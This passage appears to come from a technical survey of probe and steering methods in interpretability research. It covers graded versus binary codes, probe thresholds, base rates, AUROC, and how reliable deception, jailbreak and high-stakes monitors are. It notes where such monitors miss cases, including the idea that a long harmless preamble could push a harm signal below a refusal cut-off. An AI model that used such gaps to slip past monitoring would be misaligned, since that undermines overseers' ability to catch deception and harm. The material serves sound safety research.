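Blends are artificial, but some ordinary inputs, such as numbers, also change in small steps. Numbers cross a clear boundary at 10, where a second digit appears. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) uses this boundary to look for categorical perception. Psychologists use that term when people perceive a continuous range, such as the sounds between "b" and "p", as separate categories, and can tell two sounds apart more easily when they belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one.

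Cacioli put the numbers 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", ran them through six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and measured the distance between the activations for every pair of numbers. He then compared the measured distances with those given by two formulas. In the continuous formula, the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms. The categorical formula adds 1 to that difference if only one of the numbers is below 10. Both formulas put 8 and 9 0.12 apart, but the distance from 9 to 10 is 0.11 in the continuous formula and 1.11 in the categorical one.

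At 10 and 100, the categorical formula ranked the distances more accurately than the continuous one in all six models, at every middle layer the study focused on. The average gain in correlation was between 0.02 and 0.09 at 10, and between 0.16 and 0.48 at 100. At 15, which marks no special boundary, the continuous formula did better.

This pattern is partly graded and partly binary. The activations for 4 and 8 still differ in a way that reflects their size, so they encode the amount as well as the category. A safety concept could also have this kind of code, with degrees of harm on both sides of a boundary and an extra gap at the boundary. The steps test would then correctly show a jump, and the within-group check would correctly show an amount.

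Cacioli attributes the gap to the way numbers are written. As a comparison, he tested temperatures from −20 to 100 °C and found no gap at about 22 °C, where "cold" might become "hot" but the number of digits stays the same. This doesn't rule out gaps caused by word meanings, because "hot" is a relative adjective like "expensive", and the models may have no fixed boundary at 22 °C.

But the result is a reason for caution in safety research, where the two sides of a comparison are often worded differently. For instance, a sharp gap between the activations for the "real user" and "AI evaluator" prompts described earlier could come partly from the wording.

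The gap was also only loosely connected to the models' behavior. When asked whether a number had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen switched their answer at or near 10. In Llama 3, Cacioli added a direction for the two-digit category while the model was choosing the larger of two numbers. This changed the model's confidence by 0.62 on his scale at layer 5, but by only 0.018 at layer 16, which is in the range where the gap was clear. So a category can be easy to see at a layer where changing it has little effect.

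### Steepness over layers

Global workspace theory has also inspired a measure called the Ignition Index. In the theory, "ignition" is the sudden, all-or-none event in which information becomes widely available in the brain. In brain studies, researchers vary the strength of a stimulus, plot the response and fit an S-shaped curve. A steep curve means that a small increase in strength turns a weak response into a strong one, which is the kind of evidence needed to tell a two-state code from an amount.

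*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) keeps the strength of the input fixed, trains a probe at every layer and plots the probes' accuracy from the first layer to the last. The index is the steepness of the S-shaped curve that best fits this plot. It therefore measures how suddenly a distinction becomes readable across the layers as the model processes a text, not how the reading changes with the strength of the input.

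Steepness over layers is weak evidence of whether a code is graded. Suppose a single layer computes how dangerous a request is on a scale from 0 to 10. A probe that separates dangerous requests from safe ones would be no better than chance before that layer and nearly perfect after it, so the index would be very high even though the code has many levels. The index can also be low for a binary code, if several layers each remove some of the noise from a yes-or-no signal.

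Rahbar repeated the measurement at six input strengths, mostly by hiding a random share of the tokens, and predicted that stronger inputs would produce steeper curves. The results didn't consistently match this prediction, and several models had their steepest curves when many or all of the tokens were hidden. Many of the steepness values are also hard to interpret. In 23% of cases, the fitted value reached the procedure's maximum of 300. The average for ordinary transformers was 130, which by Rahbar's formula means that most of the rise happens within about 0.03 of a layer. With only one measurement per layer, we can't distinguish such a curve from a step.

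These data could instead be used to plot accuracy against input strength at one layer, but the plot would need careful interpretation. If a random 40% of words are hidden, the word that matters is still visible in about 60% of sentences, so accuracy could rise smoothly with strength even if the model's code for each sentence were all-or-none.

### Rounding features to on or off

If a code is binary, removing the amount should lose no information. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and on transcoders, similar networks that predict the output of one component of a model rather than rebuilding an activation. Their binary version sets the strongest few features to 1 and all the others to 0.

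The researchers did this because many features are easy to understand when strongly active but not when weakly active. In one example, values in the top 70% of a feature's range occurred in documentation inside Python code, while lower values appeared in all kinds of unrelated text, so a low value didn't mean that the text was slightly like code documentation. An auditor who treats a deception feature as a scale could misread its low values in the same way.

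To measure how understandable the features were, the researchers had a language model explain each feature from texts that activated it. A language model then used the explanation to predict which other texts would activate the feature. In SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, these predictions were at least as good for binary transcoders as for ordinary ones. But the binary transcoders reproduced the model's activations less accurately, and substituting them into the model made its next-word predictions worse. So, across the features as a whole, the amounts carried information that the model used.

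The gain in understandability also disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to features that were active more often. At one layer they examined, some of the binary transcoder's features were active on a large share of the text, one of them on more than half of the tokens, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. Most of these common features had no clear meaning. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into them.

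In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version still scored higher after the adjustment, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one measure and 0.70 against 0.67 on the other. That comparison comes from a single training run, so it is unclear whether the reversal in the small model holds generally. The researchers don't recommend binary features for most purposes and suggest that some concepts may suit a continuous value and others a binary one.

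Good results from a binary version wouldn't prove that the model's own code is binary either, because several on-or-off units can store an amount together. For example, three units worth 1, 2 and 4 can represent every whole number from 0 to 7. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also rounds features to 0 or 1, and it combines several binary values into a more precise one to recover some of the lost information.

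### An amount and a cut-off in one circuit

Averages over thousands of features don't show whether a particular concept is graded. Knowing what each part of a model does helps answer that. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. The parts of these models have few connections, so the researchers could isolate the small circuit that performs each of 20 tasks, all with two possible next tokens.

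They then replaced the value at each point in a circuit with one of two numbers, depending on whether it was above or below a cut-off, and checked how well the circuit still worked. Many circuits kept working, and those from larger models tended to hold up better, though the trend was noisy. The tasks may be one reason, since a circuit that only has to choose between two tokens may need just one distinction, even if the original value had many levels.

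Some values did seem hard to round to two states. In the clearest example, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One value in the circuit for this task has three meanings: outside any list, inside one list, and inside a list within a list. A two-valued version would have to merge two of them. In other circuits, some values grow continuously through a text, so the model gives more weight to recent tokens.

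The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues worked out has a graded code followed by a binary decision. One part of the circuit is active at every opening bracket. An attention head, a component that combines information from earlier tokens, averages this signal over the text so far, which gives a measure of nesting depth. A later attention head applies a cut-off to this measure, and the model closes two brackets only when the measure is above the cut-off.

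The average makes the depth measure unreliable in long texts. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list.

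Viewed alone, the model's output would look like an all-or-none choice between one bracket and two, while the depth measure would look like an amount that depends on the length of the text as well as on depth. If a model's refusals worked this way, a long, harmless introduction could push the harm signal in a request below the cut-off without changing the request.

### What researchers have tested so far

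None of these eight studies tested harmfulness, refusal, deception or evaluation awareness. Gao and colleagues mention deception and refusal only as subjects for future work.

| Kind of test | Study | What it was run on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the distribution | Van Rooyen | Simulated scores and human brain recordings |
| Gradual change | Janiak and colleagues | Ordinary English sentences |
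| Gradual change | Marro and colleagues | Counting, sums and simple questions about fruit |
| Gradual change | Cacioli | Numbers and temperatures |
| Steepness over layers | Rahbar | Grammar, sentence structure and types of name |
| Removing the amount | Quirke and colleagues | Ordinary text from a model's training data |
| Removing the amount | Cho and colleagues | General text and a standard set of film reviews |
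| Removing the amount | Gao and colleagues | Python code |

The methods would carry over to a safety concept with little change. In the earlier example, a user who has been drinking asks for the quickest route home by car. A researcher could write that request in 50 ways, vary the number of drinks in each from zero to nine, and use a probe to score every version for danger. The range stops at nine because the second digit in 10 could itself cause a jump in the score.

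For each wording, a graded code should produce scores that rise through many intermediate values. A binary code should produce low scores up to some number of drinks and high scores after it, with no further rise. Each of the 50 wordings needs its own plot, because pooling wordings with different thresholds could make graded scores look like two groups, or make 50 sharp switches look like one smooth rise.

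The researcher could then replace each score with the low or high average and let the model finish its reply. If the replies changed, the amount must have mattered. If they didn't, the code might be binary, or it might be graded like the nesting depth, with a later step applying a cut-off in the same place.

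## What a probe threshold assumes

In the bracket circuit, the cut-off was part of the model. Researchers choose a probe's threshold themselves, and the model may treat scores just above and just below it in the same way. Even so, it is easy to read "the probe detected deception" as a statement about where deception begins inside the model. That reading rests on an argument that people rarely spell out:

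1. The probe separates the labelled examples.
2. The labels mark which examples have the concept and which lack it.
3. Therefore, the threshold marks the point where the concept begins.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Any cut-off between 10 °C and 100 °C on a thermometer perfectly separates fridges from hot ovens, but heat doesn't begin at any of those temperatures. In the earlier two-dimensional example, every threshold between 2.2 and 5.6 separates the honest replies from the deceptive ones equally well.

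The premises also need checking.

### What separation shows

A linear probe's success at separating its training examples is almost no evidence that it detects the intended concept. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can separate 1,600 examples under almost any labelling, including a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples, and the result depends on how much these differ from the training examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. The AUROC was above 0.99 on new examples from their synthetic dataset, but averaged 0.916 on six other datasets, which included medical notes and social media posts.

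How well the two groups separate also depends on the direction. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) studied how four small models represent posts about self-harm. On one dataset, a logistic probe on Gemma-3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.969. But along the difference between the two groups' averages, the groups were only 1.18 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.80 if the scores were bell-shaped. The researchers suggest that Gemma spreads the signal over many dimensions. If so, a threshold along either direction uses only part of what the model represents.

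### Labels cut from a scale

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how high the stakes were in each example, from 1 to 10. They labelled ratings of 1–3 "low" and 8–10 "high", and discarded everything from 4 to 7 to avoid ambiguous labels. They describe the concept as fuzzy and dependent on context. The labels therefore mark the two ends of a scale rather than the presence or absence of stakes. Without the middle ratings, the training data can't show whether high stakes begin at 4 or at 7.

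Human ratings don't agree closely either. When members of the team rated some of the test examples by hand, two raters differed by 1.7 points on average. When the team converted the ratings to binary labels using a threshold of 5, the raters' labels matched 78% of the time.

In other datasets, the label records how the researchers made the example. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts. For a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to work it into an answer, and used these answers as positives and Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions as negatives. The label is binary because the researchers either gave the instruction or didn't, but answers can still vary in how much they discuss the bridge.

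The paper uses both readings. It defines a detector's output as a "binary" label for the "relative presence" of a concept, although the formula beside it allows any real number. A few lines later, it describes the score as "how strongly a concept is present", and the researchers compare that score with the yes-or-no label. They also rescale the scores so that the highest in the test set becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, so a passage's score depends partly on the other passages. None of this affects their AUROC results, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a concept is half present or mark where the concept starts.

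### What a logistic score measures

A logistic probe adds a constant to its weighted sum and applies a sigmoid to get a probability, p. Training adjusts the weights so that these probabilities fit the labels. The score before the sigmoid is the log-odds of the label, ln(p/(1 − p)).

It is easier to see what this means with two bell curves. Suppose honest replies score 2 on average and deceptive ones 7, as before, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2.5. The height of a normal curve at a score s is proportional to exp(−(s − centre)²/(2 × 2.5²)). Dividing the deceptive curve's height by the honest curve's height and taking the logarithm gives

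[(s − 2)² − (s − 7)²] / 12.5 = 0.8(s − 4.5).

The s² terms cancel because the two curves have the same width, which leaves a straight line. If half of the replies are deceptive, this line gives the log-odds that a reply with score s is deceptive. At a score of 4.5, the log-odds are 0, so the probability is 50%. At a score of 7, the log-odds are 2, so the probability is 88%.

The same cancellation happens in thousands of dimensions if the two classes are normally distributed with equal covariance, meaning they have the same spread and the same correlations between dimensions. The ideal weights are then Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages and Σ is the shared covariance matrix.

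A probe's score measures how strongly an activation favours one label over the other, which may differ from how deceptive the reply is. If the standard deviation fell from 2.5 to 1, the probability that a reply scoring 5 is deceptive would rise from 60% to 92%, though the reply would be no more deceptive. A blatant white lie can have higher log-odds than a serious fraud worded ambiguously. Extreme cases tend to be easy to label, so a probe's scores can rise with severity even if they only measure how clear each case is.

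A probe's output may not be a good probability. If a probe can separate its training examples perfectly, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so researchers add a penalty for large weights. The size of that penalty helps determine whether an example gets 0.7 or 0.99.

McKenzie and colleagues checked their probes' probabilities against GPT-4o's labels and concluded that the probes "consistently under-estimate the stakes". That wording treats the probability of a "high" label as a measure of how much is at stake. If a probe gives each conversation in a group a 60% chance of having the "high" label, and 80% of them have it, the probe is underconfident about the label, but it hasn't underestimated how much is at stake in any of the conversations.

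### From 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000

Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but positives may be rare in use. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a reply is deceptive are the log of the ratio of the two curves at its score, plus the log-odds before seeing the score. With equal numbers, the second term is zero. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, it is ln(1/999), or about −6.9.

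A reply with a score of 7, the average for deceptive replies, then has a 0.7% probability of being deceptive instead of 88%. The even-odds threshold moves from 4.5 to 13.1, which is higher than the scores of about 99% of deceptive replies. This threshold doesn't mark where deception begins, because it moves even though the model, the probe and the replies themselves are unchanged.

If the threshold stays at 4.5, the probe would catch 84 of the 100 deceptive replies among 100,000, but it would also flag about 15,850 honest ones.

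*PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives an example from detectors that read text instead of activations to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes. When one input in ten was an injection, 89% of one detector's alarms were correct. When one in 1,000 was an injection, 7% were correct. In both cases, the detector was about 75 times as likely to flag an injection as a harmless input. With 9 harmless inputs per injection, the odds that an alarm is correct are therefore about 75 to 9, or 8 to 1. With 999, they are about 75 to 999, or 1 to 13.

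*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the share of alarms that are correct over a range of plausible base rates, because the base rate is rarely known precisely.

Some rules for choosing a threshold implicitly depend on the base rate. Wu and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of positives caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They did this with 50% positives and again with about 1%. In the bell-curve example, this rule gives a threshold of 4.1 with 50% positives and 8.2 with 1%.

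The harmless cases can change too. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors on four open models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset, then tried it on harmless prompts from real users. A linear probe flagged between 12% and 26% of them, depending on the model and the source of the prompts. Resetting the threshold on real prompts reduced these false alarms, but it also cut the probe's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak from 95% to 71% in Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% in Vicuna. (The probe's training data included other prompts from the curated dataset, which probably explains some of the mismatch.)

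### What AUROC leaves open

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or on a threshold, and Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros give both as reasons for using it. But a high AUROC can hide a low detection rate, as with the Gemini transcripts described earlier.

For two normal curves of equal width, both numbers depend only on the gap between the centres in standard deviations, called d′. To get the AUROC, take one random score from each group and subtract the honest one from the deceptive one. The difference is normal with an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive with probability

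AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the honest average, the share of deceptive replies above it is

detection rate = Φ(d′ − z).

A 1% false positive rate requires a threshold at z = 2.33. In the example above, d′ is 2, so the AUROC is 0.92, but only 37% of deceptive replies score above that threshold.

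| Gap (d′) | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The formulas fit McKenzie and colleagues' probes reasonably well. An AUROC of 0.916 implies a detection rate of 35% at a 1% false positive rate, and their best probe caught 43%. The match can only be rough because both measured figures, the AUROC and the 43%, are averages over varied datasets.

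The formulas are far off for other detectors. They predict that Zhang and colleagues' deception probe would catch 71% of the deceptive Gemini transcripts at the same strictness, but it caught 19%. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar gap with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. MTK's AUROC was 0.942 for one family of jailbreaks against Llama-2. For that AUROC and a 5% false positive rate, the formulas predict a detection rate of 72%, but the measured rate was 11%.

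This happened because nearly all the jailbreaks in that family scored within a narrow band. Lowering the threshold past the band raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection from 11% to 100%. About 94% of harmless prompts scored below the band, which is enough for an AUROC of 0.94 regardless of the threshold. A jump like this comes from similar prompts getting similar scores, though it could be mistaken for a boundary in the model.

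### A boundary or a policy

A threshold can be an estimate of a boundary inside the model or a decision about how much risk to accept. One way to tell them apart is by what would justify moving the threshold. If it is an estimate, researchers should move it when new experiments show that the model's behaviour switches at a different score. If it is a decision about risk, they should move it when false alarms start to do more harm, even if they have learned nothing new about the model.

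The best threshold for a policy depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. Flagging a reply is worthwhile if the odds that it is deceptive exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag a reply that is only 1% likely to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) takes this view of deception probes and says that "organizational risk tolerance" should determine the balance between misses and false alarms.

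Zero can look like a natural boundary that needs no such decision. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards refusing and then offering a safe alternative, but only if a score is above zero. The score is the cosine similarity between the activation at the prompt's last token and a refusal direction, averaged over all layers. They call zero a "parameter-free, sign-based intervention boundary" because a positive cosine means that the two vectors point in broadly the same direction.

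A cosine of zero marks a right angle, but it isn't necessarily a meaningful threshold for refusal. The cosine's sign depends on where the activation lies relative to the origin, the point where every number is zero, and the origin needn't represent an absence of refusal. In the two-dimensional example, all four replies have positive scores along the deception direction, so a threshold of zero would flag the honest ones too.

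Kwon and colleagues also tested other thresholds on two models. Zero gave the best accuracy and F1 score on both, while lower thresholds triggered steering too often and higher ones too rarely. This is a good reason to use zero on those models, separate from the one about signs, but the researchers don't claim that zero is best everywhere. With the threshold fixed, adding a harmless exchange before each harmful request reduced the share of requests that triggered steering from 93.0% to 89.5%.

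Bajwa and Poesio avoid choosing a threshold when they evaluate their probes. They argue that monitoring depends on the ranking, and that no threshold is comparable between types of probe or between datasets. Thresholds could differ between types of probe just because the units differ, as water freezes at 0 °C and at 32 °F. Differing thresholds between datasets are more of a problem for the boundary view, because the probe and its units stay the same. If the right threshold still changes, either the score also reflects other differences between the datasets or there is no fixed boundary.

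A ranking is enough for choosing which transcripts to review, as in Anthropic's audit, but not for a probe that blocks replies automatically, because each reply must be either blocked or allowed.

### How recent monitoring probes set their cut-offs

McKenzie and colleagues suggest different thresholds for different uses of the same probe. At a 1% false positive rate, they consider the detection rate too low for a probe that works alone and whose false alarms directly affect users. If a flag only triggers further analysis inside the company, they think false positive rates of 20–40% could be reasonable. In the bell-curve example, a 1% rate requires a threshold of 7.8, while rates of 20–40% correspond to thresholds from 4.1 down to 2.6. A change in how flags are handled would therefore be enough to move the threshold from above the average deceptive reply to just above the average honest one.

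Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini makes the policy explicit. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on a validation set, with a weight of 5 for missed attacks and 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts. (A weight of 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions affected only the final comparison, because the validation set had no such questions.)

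With these weights, the best threshold is the score that is 50/5 = 10 times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts, because moving the threshold slightly from there adds as much weighted error as it removes. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, using this threshold would amount to treating a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it to 5 because the probes missed too many. They published both sets of results. For the type of probe they selected for further experiments, the change had these effects:

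| Error | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on short security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |

Some of the difference may come from the choice of training run rather than the threshold, because the researchers also used the weighted error to pick the best of 100 runs. But they changed the weight because they judged the misses unacceptable, not because they had learned where harmfulness begins in Gemini.

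Both teams also tried sending uncertain cases to a larger model. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Prompts scoring below the lower one pass, those scoring above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large.

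McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the larger model the cases closest to the median score. This makes sense on their test sets, where half the examples are high-stakes and the median lies between the two groups. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median would be in the middle of the low-stakes group, and the larger model would mostly get typical harmless conversations. They say they wouldn't recommend this rule for real deployment.

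Sending prompts with middling scores to a second, more capable model assumes that those scores reflect uncertainty. If it is unclear whether a prompt asks for an attack, the second model may be able to resolve the question. But if the prompt clearly asks for something mildly harmful, there is little uncertainty to resolve, and the second model has to apply its own cut-off for harm.

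## What steering along a direction assumes

Steering changes an activation, whereas a probe only reads it. The steering strength can be any number, so the method treats a concept as an amount that researchers can add or remove. But researchers usually judge success by whether a behaviour appears, including when they steer refusal or evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) varied the strength of deception and roleplay features in Llama 3.3 70B from −0.6 to +0.6. At each setting, they asked the model ten times whether it was conscious. The share of "yes" answers was close to its maximum when they suppressed the features and fell sharply when they amplified them. Each reply was counted as yes or no, so the share across ten replies could take eleven values.

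Steering along a direction assumes that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls this assumption scalability. It makes sense for size or sentiment, which have a natural order, but it is less clear what distance would mean for a category such as "French". Braun also cites experiments by Csordás and colleagues on small networks, in which short and long distances along the same line represented different classes rather than different intensities.

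Successful steering doesn't confirm the assumption. Suppose a model flatters the user whenever its score along some direction is above 5. Adding 2 to every score has the same effect on its replies as lowering the cut-off from 5 to 3, so we can't tell from the replies whether the model now represents more flattery or flatters at a lower score. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes steering as a change in the cut-off, which psychologists call the criterion. The study tested steering on 16 models with a benchmark about when to act, looking for steering strengths that moved the criterion but kept d′ stable, where d′ measures how well a model tells cases apart. It found none for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

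### Why a word's probability rises and then falls

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how steering strength affects a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each text contains tokens from only one group, and a token is more likely to follow a text from its own group than a text from another. The model has one activation for each text and multiplies it by a table of weights to give every token a score, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The researchers assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

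The steering direction is, as usual, the average activation after texts with the concept minus the average after texts without it. Because the step from activation to logits is linear, each unit of strength adds a fixed amount, M, to a token's logit. M is the token's average log probability after texts with the concept minus its average log probability after texts without it, up to a constant that all tokens share and that cancels out in the softmax. At strength α, a token's probability is therefore proportional to its original probability times exp(αM).

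Suppose a researcher steers such a model towards joy, and the model can output only "the" (M = 0), "happy" (M = 1) or "ecstatic" (M = 2).

| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joy word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 82% | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| 2 | 51% | 20% | 29% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 17% | 67% | 84% |
| 4 | 3% | 8% | 89% | 97% |

The probability of "happy" rises relative to that of "the" at every step, but that of "ecstatic" rises faster, and eventually the probabilities of the other two both fall. A word's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards words with a high M, so this average keeps rising and eventually passes every M except the highest.

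This explains the paper's main theorem. As steering strength increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that it only rises for tokens with the highest M and only falls for those with the lowest. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it, and each peak's position depends on the prompt. The target concept's total probability only rises, following an S-shaped curve as in the last column of the table.

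The S-shaped curve is weak evidence for a graded reading, because the concepts in this model are defined as binary, so every token or text either belongs to a concept or doesn't. The curve is smooth because the softmax turns steadily changing logits into probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1.

The researchers checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying. Most of the tokens they plotted rose and then fell, as predicted. To measure a whole concept, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength. Gemma 3 12B labelled each reply 1 if the concept was present and 0 if it wasn't. The average labels mostly followed an S-curve, though less cleanly for lying than for joy.

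Some of the exceptions came from the labels. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from replies with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil because its instructions accepted any related word, even in nonsense. Stricter instructions removed much of the early rise, so the dip depended largely on the judge's cut-off.

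Real transformers also rescale their activations, which the simplified model leaves out. At very high strengths, the added direction outweighs everything else, and the next word no longer depends on the prompt.

### Equal steps in log-odds

The simplest S-curve comes from adding the same amount to a behaviour's log-odds with each unit of steering strength. Suppose a behaviour appears in 2% of replies, so its log-odds are ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.9, and each unit adds 2.

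| Strength | Log-odds | Replies with the behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% |
| 1 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 89% |

The three steps are equal in log-odds, but they raise the rate by 11, 40 and 36 percentage points. A researcher who tried only strengths 1 and 2 might think the behaviour had suddenly switched on.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They steered the model towards personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist, asked whether various statements were something it would say, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. They also put examples of the persona's answers before the question. In their formula, the two methods simply add up:

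log-odds = a × strength + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the starting point, N is the number of examples and α (no longer the steering strength) makes each extra example count for less than the one before. With a = 2 and b = −3.9 as above, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, it takes 16 examples to make the persona's answer more likely than not without steering, but only 4 at steering strength 1. Near the point where the probability is one half, a small change in the steering strength or the number of examples can change the behaviour a great deal.

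The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The formula holds only for strengths from roughly −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. In a few models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the log-odds as the model's belief about whether the persona is present or absent. Steering changes the persona's prior probability, and the examples provide evidence for it. Under this interpretation, confidence is graded but the property is yes-or-no, so stronger steering toward a psychopath persona makes the model more confident that the persona is present without making the persona more extreme. Bigelow and colleagues also note that their formula fits averages of the model's behaviour better than the raw data.

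### How abrupt switches average to a smooth curve

Averages can hide what happens on individual prompts. Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts, and each one switches abruptly from never producing the behaviour to always producing it. Two prompts produce it without steering. Another 11 switch between strengths 0 and 1, 40 between 1 and 2, 36 between 2 and 3, and the last 11 at higher strengths. The average rates are then 2%, 13%, 53% and 89%, exactly as in the table above. (The two curves match at every strength, not just these four, if the switching points follow a logistic distribution with its centre at 1.95 and a scale of 0.5.)

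The average curve can look the same whether replies change gradually on every prompt or switch abruptly at different strengths on different prompts. Telling these cases apart requires more than one reply to the same prompt.

| Test at strength 2, except the last row | Every prompt changes gradually | Each prompt switches abruptly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reply per prompt | 53 of 100 show the behaviour | 53 of 100 show the behaviour |
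| Chance that two replies to the same prompt match | 50% | 100% |
| Prompts where ten replies all match | 0.2% | 100% |
| Extra strength that takes one prompt from 25% to 75% | 1.1 units | Almost none |

The replies must involve some randomness. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most likely token, so repeated replies to one prompt are identical. Each prompt would then appear to switch abruptly even if the probabilities changed smoothly. For one-word answers, researchers can avoid sampling by reading the probabilities directly, as Bigelow and colleagues did. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' 32 replies per prompt would be enough for this test, but their concept curves average over the 12 prompts.

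*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports an average score that describes few of the individual replies. The researchers adjusted the strength of each sparse autoencoder feature until a judge's average score for the model's first attempts was 30 out of 100. Individual scores fell into two groups because most replies either stayed on topic or broke down completely. The strength needed also varied considerably between features. The scores pool different prompts and random seeds, so they don't show whether a single prompt could produce both kinds of reply.

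### Ramps and steps in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued about the same problem for years. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, decides which way most of them are going and reports its choice with an eye movement. Researchers record neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the brain involved in such choices. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* describes how the average firing rate ramps up before an eye movement towards a neuron's preferred location, and rises faster when the motion is clearer. Many researchers took the ramp to be a running total of the evidence.

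In 2015, Latimer and colleagues argued that on individual trials, many LIP neurons jump from one firing rate to another instead of ramping gradually. If the jumps happen at different times on different trials, the average across trials is still a ramp. Similarly, if steering makes a model's response jump at different strengths on different prompts, the average across prompts will change gradually with strength.

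Single-trial recordings didn't settle the dispute, because they are noisy and the statistical comparisons are fragile. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports a similar difficulty with dopamine signals in animals that chose when to move. About half of the trials fitted a ramp best and about half fitted a step. The study also cites a suggestion that the choice of sampling distribution can reverse the classification in simulated data where the right answer is known.

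The researchers still favoured ramps, partly because of a test with several thresholds. A jumping signal crosses low and high thresholds at the same time, while a ramping signal crosses the high one later. The last row of the table above applies this idea to steering.

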